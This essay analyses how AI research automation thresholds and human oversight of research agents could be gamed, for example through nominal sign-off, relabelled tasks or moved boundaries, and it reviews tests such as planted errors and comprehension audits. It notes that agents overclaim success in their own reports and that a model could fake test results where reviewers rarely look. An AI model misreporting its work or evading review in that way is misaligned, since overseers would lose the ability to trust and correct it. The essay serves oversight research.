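# Nominal human sign-off and other ways to game AI research automation thresholds

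## What an AI research automation threshold is and how it can be gamed

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build and improve AI systems. AI already does a large share of the programming at leading AI companies, and some scientists, strategists and governments want to limit how far automation can go, or attach consequences to going further. A research automation threshold is a stated level of AI involvement in AI research beyond which a rule, treaty or threat takes effect. Applying a threshold requires measuring a programme and comparing the result, called its reading, with the threshold. The reading may differ from how automated the programme really is, and a government or company that wants to stay under the threshold may find it easier to change the reading than the programme. Gaming a threshold means lowering the reading, by legal or covert means, without reducing the actual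 automation.

### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting datasets together. They run the experiments, sometimes monitoring many machines for failures. They then analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. These activities include work on safety and security as well as on making systems more capable.

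A research agent is an AI system that carries out such tasks with little step-by-step direction. Someone who asks a chatbot for a snippet of code still directs every step, whereas someone working with a research agent states an aim, such as finding out whether a change in the training data raises a model's score on a test, and the agent writes the code, launches the runs, fixes what breaks and reports an analysis. There are many degrees between these cases, and Chan and colleagues use the word "automation" for all of them, from an AI that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.

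Programming is the part of AI research that has been automated furthest. In the filing for its stock market listing, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Both disclosures appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign statement against the company. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. There is less evidence that AI can choose research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

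### Why full automation worries states

The worry is mostly about speed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Together, the copies would match the raw working pace of a million researchers who never stop. Hendrycks and his coauthors do not assume a millionfold gain, and experiments also need chips, which extra researchers can't supply. They consider an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

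When a state automates its research, a rival government could lose whether or not that state keeps control of the result. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that reveal where submarines hide and missile defences that stop a retaliatory strike. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even allies would have cause for grave concern. Even a modest, steady gain could worry a rival, since a lead might last for years.

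The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state with fully automated research could scale up its effort so much that a gap of months would widen. They base this on what company leaders expect of AI-led research, not on an observed case. Governments may act before there is one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Days later President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI.

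### The proposal to deter it by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from aggressive bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that attempts one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers quietly spoil its training, and then to open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of datacentres. The next step is physical strikes on datacentres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, followed by broader hostilities. One difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence matters a great deal for any threshold. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds, so it must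 judge from outside how far that project has got.

The threat chiefly targets what the three call an intelligence recursion. They define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", unlike today's practice, in which AI only assists researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja repeat the definition and say the clearest case for action is a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state that engineers the next generation of AI with full autonomy. David Abecassis had objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if that estimate proves too optimistic.

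Because the definition says "fully", a literal reading lets a programme escape it by keeping a single person in the loop, whatever that person does. Hendrycks and Khoja seem not to intend this, since elsewhere in the same essay they say human oversight "would be minimal" in a recursion, which implies that some could remain. They also say a line need not be precise to deter. But a government accused of crossing it would surely point to the word "fully".

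### How other lines are worded

Scientists had drawn a similar line a year earlier. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of researchers from several countries, convened in Beijing. Attendees included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that AI systems must not be able to replicate or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a laboratory could not avoid the rule by having one model build a different one. Because the rule requires both approval and assistance, a programme in which people approved everything but helped with nothing would break it.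 However, the statement sets no minimum for either, and a signature counts as explicit approval.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They propose a definition that doesn't depend on approval. Under it, agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering if the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Nominal sign-off can't change whether a laboratory meets this definition. But applying it requires estimating the effects of two things that have not happened, and the people best placed to do so work for the laboratory. Clymer and colleagues also propose a higher threshold, at which agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with help from at most a handful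 of people with generic technical skills. This threshold is more specific about how little human help the agents would need. They offer both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it would be unfair to fault them for not working as triggers.

Governments have so far committed to much less. In September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They declare that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and they ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could verify standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not specify which capabilities would count or at what level, and they propose no consequence for crossing a threshold beyond convening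 states. They also do not mention recursive self-improvement, the common name for AI that improves AI. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) by calling for immediate limits on companies' use of it.

Three days after the leaders' text, on 24 September, civil-society groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Its signatories urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, and complain that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to build on those limits to create a "common, independently verified threshold". The signatories thus specify who should do the measuring, which neither the scientists in Beijing nor the national leaders had done, but they define neither self-improvement nor the level of it that counts as too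 much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes the wider field similarly, with broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on what it should look like.

### The parts of a threshold that can move

Turning any of these thresholds into a working rule requires deciding what people must do, whose work counts, which activities count and where. To see why each decision matters, suppose a programme completes 100,000 research tasks a week, of which research agents do 97,000 and people do 3,000. The metric is the agents' share of tasks, which is 97%, and the threshold is 95%.

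The human role in a task determines whether it counts as the agents' or as human. If the rule counts a task as human whenever a person has approved it, the programme's managers need signatures on 2,001 of the agents' tasks to bring the reading just below 95%. The agents' count then falls to 94,999 out of an unchanged total of 100,000. The only change in the laboratory is that some staff now spend part of the week signing. This is nominal sign-off, meaning recorded human approval that does not rest on understanding or on a real chance of refusal.

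A threshold's boundary is the set of organisations, activities and places that it counts. Moving an agent task outside the boundary lowers the total as well as the agent count, so it changes the reading less than relabelling the task as human. If the managers hide *x* agent tasks, the reading becomes (97,000 − *x*) / (100,000 − *x*), which drops below 95% only when *x* exceeds 40,000. They must therefore hide twenty times as many tasks as they would need to relabel. Governments are good at operations of this size and could do it in several ways. For example, if the rule covers only named companies, a contractor or a military institute could do the work. Clymer and colleagues frame their definition around "an AI development lab", which leaves open how to treat a programme spread over five labs.

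Activities leave even more room for gaming, because there is no agreed list of what counts as research. Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 metrics of automation, warn that companies with different ways of working may sort their computing into inconsistent categories. They also exclude staff who build products on top of existing AI systems from their count of researchers. The exclusion is sensible, but a dishonest company could move people or tasks into the excluded category. A manager can also lower measured automation by adding human tasks to the total. In the invented programme, 2,106 more human tasks a week bring the figure below 95%, although the agents do exactly as much as before. The added tasks can be real, since Chan and colleagues list meetings and reading papers among ordinary research activities, and a busy laboratory has plenty of both.

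AI agents can run in a datacentre in one country while the people directing them are in another. None of the thresholds above has a rule for this case. Hendrycks and Khoja write of a fleet of AIs "in a rival state", but a fleet on rented machines in a third country doesn't fit that phrase well.

A fifth way to game a threshold is to choose a favourable baseline or test. Some thresholds, including company ones, compare present work with an earlier or imagined state of affairs, so the result depends on the starting point. Others depend on how well a system performs in a test, and Chan and colleagues point out that such results vary with the task set-up and the software surrounding the model. A programme can therefore lower its measured result without hiding any tasks.

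Even an honestly reported share of automated tasks can miss a large change in the pace of research. Chan and colleagues observe that AI research might be almost fully automated but still held up by one human activity, such as setting the general direction. If agents then took over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. For example, if 100 of the invented programme's 3,000 human tasks were of this kind, handing them to agents would raise the automated share only from 97% to 97.1%. A state that monitored only this share would see almost no change at the moment it most wanted to detect.

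### Who has reason to under-report

For now, companies often have more reason to advertise their systems' capabilities than to understate them. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them for marketing and recruitment. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Penalties for high automation figures would reverse this incentive. Chan and colleagues note that companies would collect most of the metrics themselves and "could understate the degree of automation for fear of government intervention", though they give no example of this. They add that individual researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. They propose that independent bodies corroborate companies' figures or collect the data themselves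 under a standard protocol.

The remedy suits companies better than states. A company is subject to laws it doesn't make. It may have to admit auditors, it answers to investors for what it files, and its employees can leave, talk, or sign open letters by the thousand. A determined state is a government that controls its laboratories, records and staff, and will make large sacrifices to stay under a threshold on paper. It can classify the work, choose which auditors enter and tell its researchers what to write down. It also helps draft any treaty, so it can bargain for an exemption it plans to use later. Under MAIM, a high reading could lead to sabotage or, in the worst case, missile strikes, so the threat meant to discourage full automation also gives a state that wants it anyway the strongest reason to hide it. Stopping is also hard because, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, each company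 and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A rival does not have to rely on what a government reports, because it can spy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to spy on one another's projects, and think that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether the project complies. Espionage would expose a crude fraud in which the published figures differ from the internal ones. It would help less if the state's own researchers routinely filed agent tasks as human ones, because the internal records would then match the published figures. A spy who copied the approval log would find 2,001 more signatures a week than before, all genuine, and would still have to work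 out whether the people who signed had read anything.

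## How human sign-off becomes nominal

When someone approves an agent's work, the log records their name and the time. The entry looks the same whether they studied the work for an hour or never opened it, so a rule that counts approvals treats both cases alike. Managers can make approval nominal on purpose, but it can also become nominal without anyone intending it, and this seems to be happening in AI projects whose staff have no threshold to evade.

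### Why one approval step is enough

A single human step takes a programme outside a definition that uses the words "fully autonomous", so its managers can pick whichever step is least burdensome. If the definition applies to the programme as a whole, they might need only an official to authorise each new training run, perhaps a dozen times a year, while agents do everything in between.

A more recent wording has the same weakness. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid" recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was weighing ways to pace AI development, not drafting a treaty. A company that means well can make the oversight meaningful, but a government that only wants to comply with the letter of the rule need only appoint an overseer.

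*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a stricter reading of the Beijing scientists' phrase "explicit human approval and assistance". It argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless", so honouring the statement means keeping people who understand the work. The scientists probably wanted this, though their text does not require it.

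Rules that apply to each task take more work to evade. In the invented programme, agents complete 97,000 research tasks a week and people complete 3,000. Suppose a treaty measures the share of tasks that agents complete with no human approval. At first the reading is 97%. The managers then appoint 100 approvers, each of whom spends 30 hours a week on reviews. Their combined 3,000 hours allow 1 minute and 51 seconds per agent task. By the end of the week every agent task has a signature and the reading is zero, although the agents have done the same work at the same speed.

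If the agents' output doubles, the approvers have 56 seconds per task and the reading is still zero. Some tasks, such as renaming a file, need no more than that. But if a proper review took half an hour on average, 100 approvers could review only 6,000 tasks a week. That is about 6% of the total before the doubling, and reviewing all of it would take more than 1,600 approvers. Almost any government can find 100 people to sign, but few laboratories have 1,600 spare people who understand frontier AI research.

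### How approval loses its content

Real laboratories already have a similar imbalance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than humans. If the researchers did nothing but check agents, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and their other work leaves them less time than that.

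Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

Managers can save time by letting one signature cover many tasks. Batch approval can still be meaningful. A chief engineer who approves a bridge has not inspected every weld, but knows the design and who did the inspecting. But the larger the batch, the more work a refusal delays. An approver who objects to one task in a batch of 970 must either let it through or hold up the other 969. With batches of that size, each of the 100 approvers in the invented programme would sign once a week.

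Under approval by default, a change goes ahead without a signature unless someone objects in time. Standing permissions, which let an agent take certain kinds of action without asking, are similar because one past decision covers every later use.

AI companies already manage some of their agents by exception. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale of AI adoption devised by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. At step 3, automatic reviews check the code and people step in only when something goes wrong. In July 2026, Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents.

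The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's systems for checking agents' completed actions flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic published these figures as a measure of oversight and did not call the arrangement approval, but a state with a similar arrangement could report that its staff had approved everything they didn't stop.

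Approvers with two minutes per task will usually read a summary, and the easiest one to get is written by the agent that did the work. Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An approver who read only the agent's claim might well approve failed work.

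Laboratories can ask a second model to check the first. An OpenAI researcher known as roon, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the model Astra read the first one's output. He thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. A second copy may catch mistakes, but it probably shares some of the first one's blind spots, and the person who signs still hasn't seen the code or the experiment.

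People who stop doing a job also get worse at judging it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. A research group's approvers could therefore start out competent and lose that competence while still in the job. A state that wants compliant approvers can get them sooner by giving the job to clerks.

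Expertise doesn't help if the approver can't refuse. In the invented programme, an approver who spends an hour on one suspicious task falls 32 tasks behind, and whoever sets the quota will notice. A manager can also pass a refused task to someone more willing to approve it. In a state laboratory, the approver works for the government that wants the signature. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person held responsible for a system they can't understand or control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. This gives a determined state another reason to use human approvers, since it can blame them if something goes wrong.

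### Thinner review in open-source AI projects

Much of this can happen without any plan to deceive. Bodkin and colleagues looked for declining attention in open-source AI software, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They compared activity in 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations across two periods: the first quarter of 2024, before agentic coding tools were common, and the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

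They analyzed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They counted an accepted change as reviewed if at least one human other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of submission. To gauge attention, they counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines, per thousand lines of reviewed code. They separated changes that carried traces of AI tools from the rest, and set apart 42 high-volume accounts, each with at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter.

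| Source of the change | Reviewed by a human, early 2024 | Reviewed by a human, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI | no such changes found | 71% | no such changes found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

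Among changes from ordinary accounts with no traces of AI, the share that a human reviewed hardly moved, while the comment rate fell by more than half. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes drew comments at 36% of the early-2024 rate. A threshold based on whether someone had reviewed each change would have shown almost no difference in these projects, although reviewers seem to have been giving each line much less attention.

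People did more reviewing, but the amount of code grew faster. With the high-volume accounts excluded, the monthly figures imply that people wrote about 17,000 line comments in January 2024 and about 37,000 in June 2026. Over the same period, the amount of reviewed code rose from roughly 4 million lines a month to 21 million, partly because the sample had more active projects by then.

The figure for high-volume accounts needs the most caution. Human review of their changes dropped below 30% in February 2026 and stayed there, but Bodkin and colleagues define these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI had written the changes. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, the review rate fell much less, from about 50% in early 2024 to a quarterly median of 40%. Much of the steeper fall therefore probably came from projects that became active later. Still, high-volume accounts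 matter more than they used to, because their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

Fewer comments do not prove that people understand less, because AI may write cleaner code and automated reviewers may catch small mistakes before a person looks. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems right. They also warn that their method misses a good deal of AI use, so the group without traces of AI must contain some AI-assisted changes. That may be one reason its comment rate has fallen towards the rate for changes known to involve AI. The gap in review rates between these two groups, typically about eight percentage points, disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

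### Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies publish little about how carefully their staff review AI's work, but two have published figures on how much people are involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, as of August.

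*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a scale from 0 to 5 on which level 4 is called "Leads". At this level the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At level 5 the AI works from end to end "with little or no human involvement". Bodkin and colleagues observe that level 4 does not require the human to understand the outputs. A laboratory could therefore keep classifying work as level 4 even after its staff had stopped supervising and correcting the AI and only approved its outputs.

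An honest rater might still put such work at level 5, since the definition allows for a little human involvement. But the rater would have to know what the approvers actually did, and Epoch AI concedes that its own ratings are "quite subjective". Anthropic had Claude do the rating. IT之家 reports that the company grouped about 15,000 tasks, drawn from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, into 542 categories. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

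Headlines such as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) featured the 26% figure, but a threshold based on full autonomy would depend on the share of work at level 5. According to IT之家, none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached that level in August, and the share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. Claude's role thus grew greatly in six months, while the share of fully autonomous work presumably stayed at zero.

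Google DeepMind's figure sounds more reassuring. The news site Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and adds that humans remain involved although AI is automating parts of the work.

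The 88% and the 26% are compatible because Google counts code changes, whereas Anthropic counts tasks across the whole of research. If an engineer gives an agent a broad request, corrects it once and approves the result, Google might count a change that a human steered, while Anthropic might count a task that Claude led. A company that wanted a lower reading could switch from Anthropic's description to Google's without saying anything false. Bodkin and colleagues complain that none of the metrics from Anthropic and OpenAI covers whether staff understand the work, and the 88% doesn't cover it either.

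Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to let human review weaken. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating more and more of AI development to AI because this speeds up its work. Human review then becomes the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this had already happened inside the company, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. A manager under competitive pressure can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or ask for less review. Asking for less review is the cheapest option, and the approval log looks the same afterwards.

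### Doctors and loan officers who signed in bulk

Insurance and mortgage lending show how cursory approval can become when volume is high and the rules still require a responsible person to decide. In 2023 the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the American health insurer Cigna turned down certain claims. A computer program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, because the patients had already been treated.

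In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That is about one a minute over 170 working hours. He claimed in affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts, but admitted under oath that he had not checked most of them. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and in 2012 it and four other large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

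The approvers in the invented programme have more than 90 times as long per decision as Cigna's doctors had, and nearly twice as long as Stephan had, but the comparison still isn't encouraging. Both companies' files contained real signatures by employees with the right job titles. Outsiders learned how little review lay behind those signatures from Cigna's internal documents and from sworn testimony in GMAC's case. A determined state can keep its documents secret and make sure its approvers never testify.

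### When light review makes sense

A laboratory could answer that reading less is the right response to better AI. Programmers don't read the machine code that their compilers produce, and nobody thinks them negligent. Checking everything also takes a lot of expert time. Suppose one in every 1,000 agent tasks in the invented programme has a serious flaw, which makes 97 a week. Reviewing every task for half an hour would take 48,500 hours a week, or 500 hours for each flaw found, even if the reviewers never missed one. A sensible manager would check a sample, examine the riskiest changes closely and approve the rest without review.

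How well light review works depends on how reliable the agents are, which varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Light review may be reasonable for watching a training run, but it would be reckless for inference code. OpenAI also reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, so its researchers were evidently still doing much more than signing off.

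The consequences of a missed flaw matter too. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that gets into a trained model may require retraining and may be impossible to detect. Sampling also protects better against accidents than against a model that has learned to fake its test results, since such a model may do so only where a reviewer is unlikely to look.

But if the agents do become so reliable that two minutes is the right amount of review, the approvers contribute almost nothing to the research, and the programme has reached the condition that worries rival states. Under MAIM, the danger is how fast a rival's AI improves itself, which doesn't depend on whether its approvers are careless or have nothing to correct. So anyone who argues that light review is safe is, for this purpose, admitting that the programme is close to fully automated. A rival would also struggle to prove bad faith, because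 a state that staged its approvals could offer the same defence as a laboratory that had thought carefully about which work to review closely.

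## Tests for whether human approval is real

European judges have had to decide whether a person who approved a machine's decision really took part in it. Their cases concern drivers and borrowers, but the dispute resembles the one a rival state would have with an AI laboratory. In both, an organisation claims that its staff review what the software does, while outsiders suspect that the staff only sign off on it.

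### How European law treats token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" leaves the same loophole as "fully" does in definitions of automated research. Regulators tried to close it with guidelines. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, these require a person's involvement to be more than symbolic, and that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

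Judges in Amsterdam had to apply this idea after Uber cut off four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a risk team made the decision. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the first court accepted this because the drivers did not contest it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The drivers would have struggled to contest it, because they could not see what the risk team did.

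The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the judges' conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two employees took the final step under protocols that told them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. But Uber could not explain how those employees had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed that driver first. A driver can confirm or deny being interviewed, but a review of an experiment has no interviewee who could do the same.

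The judges also held that drivers have a right to an explanation of an automated decision only when it is solely automated, a reading that Metikoš criticises. A driver who suspects that the human review was token must therefore show this before getting the information that would help to show it. An inspector would have the same problem under a treaty that granted access only to programmes already over the threshold.

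Uber did not give the drivers the information immediately after they won. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that Uber forfeited €4,000 a day for failing to follow the order to explain its decisions. The total amounts to 146 days of delay. In August 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty more than a thousand times larger. *Automated decisions*, by the French regulator CNIL, describes the Dutch finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in some suspensions and deactivations. Uber maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

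In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It warned that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of companies circumventing the rules on automated decisions.

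By this reasoning, an agent's proposal in a laboratory would count as the decision if approvers almost always accept the agent's proposals, whatever their reason. That suits a threshold meant to catch fast, self-directed research.

### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers decide for themselves whether their hiring software is covered. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify the candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion reached some other way. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't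 apply, without having to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have judged its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the rule. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

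A company under Article 22 also makes the first judgement about its own software, but a court can overrule it. If a research threshold let each government decide whether its own approvers exercised real discretion, it would work like the New York law, and rivals would learn little when a government reported nothing.

### Refusal rates and time per decision

The SCHUFA reasoning depends on how often people depart from what the machine proposes. An inspector at a laboratory could check this with the refusal rate, the share of requests that approvers turn down. If 100 approvers sign 97,000 agent tasks in a week and refuse none, the inspector could reasonably doubt that they are exercising judgement.

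However, a low refusal rate can mislead, because an approver may have a large effect by sending work back for correction without ever formally refusing it. A secret US court that rules on government surveillance requests refused 11 of nearly 34,000 between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that over three months about 24% of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions.

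Counting corrections as well as refusals would help, and AI companies already publish a similar measure: how often people intervene in agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues call this intervention rate the closest existing proxy for understanding, but object that it does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

A determined state could produce any refusal rate it wanted. Managers in the invented programme could reach 5% by telling approvers to refuse 4,850 tasks a week, which the agents would resubmit with trivial changes. The agents could even write faulty drafts for approvers to refuse. So although a refusal rate of zero is some evidence against a programme, a healthy-looking rate is almost no evidence that its approval is real.

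Time per decision can be gamed in similar ways. Staff can leave a file open while they do something else, and managers can bundle tasks. If each signature in the invented programme covered 100 tasks, the average time per decision would rise from under two minutes to about three hours. An inspector can avoid relying on the log by dividing the approvers' total working hours by the number of agent tasks, but the state could respond by listing more approvers, including engineers who work on something else.

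Bodkin and colleagues suggest richer measures taken from transcripts of people's exchanges with agents, such as how long people inspected an agent's output, how often they probed its reasoning and whether they revised its documentation. Most of these measures need internal data, and nobody has piloted them. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use them to decide where to look harder, and warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding. A state that holds all the transcripts could edit them, as it could its other records.

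### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, an inspector inserts a known flaw into an agent's work and checks whether the approver stops it. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In a harsher version, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry banned items through airport checkpoints, and ABC News reported in 2015 that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints' own records would have looked normal, because the screeners were at their posts and processed every passenger.

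A few planted errors can expose approvers who read nothing. Suppose careful reviewers would catch 60% of a certain kind of flaw. The chance that they would miss ten out of ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. Missing all ten would therefore be strong evidence that the approvers weren't reading, provided the 60% rate is accurate for the flaws planted. Inspectors would need to measure that rate in a trial with reviewers known to be careful.

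Chan and colleagues proposed a related exercise, oversight red-teaming, in which a laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the exercise, as described, mainly tests automated safeguards. A planted-error test has the same problem if approvers may use AI, because an approver can rely on a second model to find the flaw and recommend refusal. The laboratory then scores well even though no human understood the work.

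Planting an error also requires altering live research, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors do that. Even a friendly inspector might fail to remove the error before it reached a trained model. A state could plausibly cite this risk as a reason to plant the errors itself, which would let it warn the approvers in advance.

### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit is an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues designed it as a condition for continuing development. It is one way to check whether developers follow the earlier recommendations of Clymer and colleagues, which were to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and not to rely on AI to judge safety evidence without compelling grounds to trust it.

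Auditors work inside the laboratory for months and follow its projects. They select a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, either at random or because it is important or something about it looks neglected. A contribution is defined by its purpose, so one may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much the AI did.

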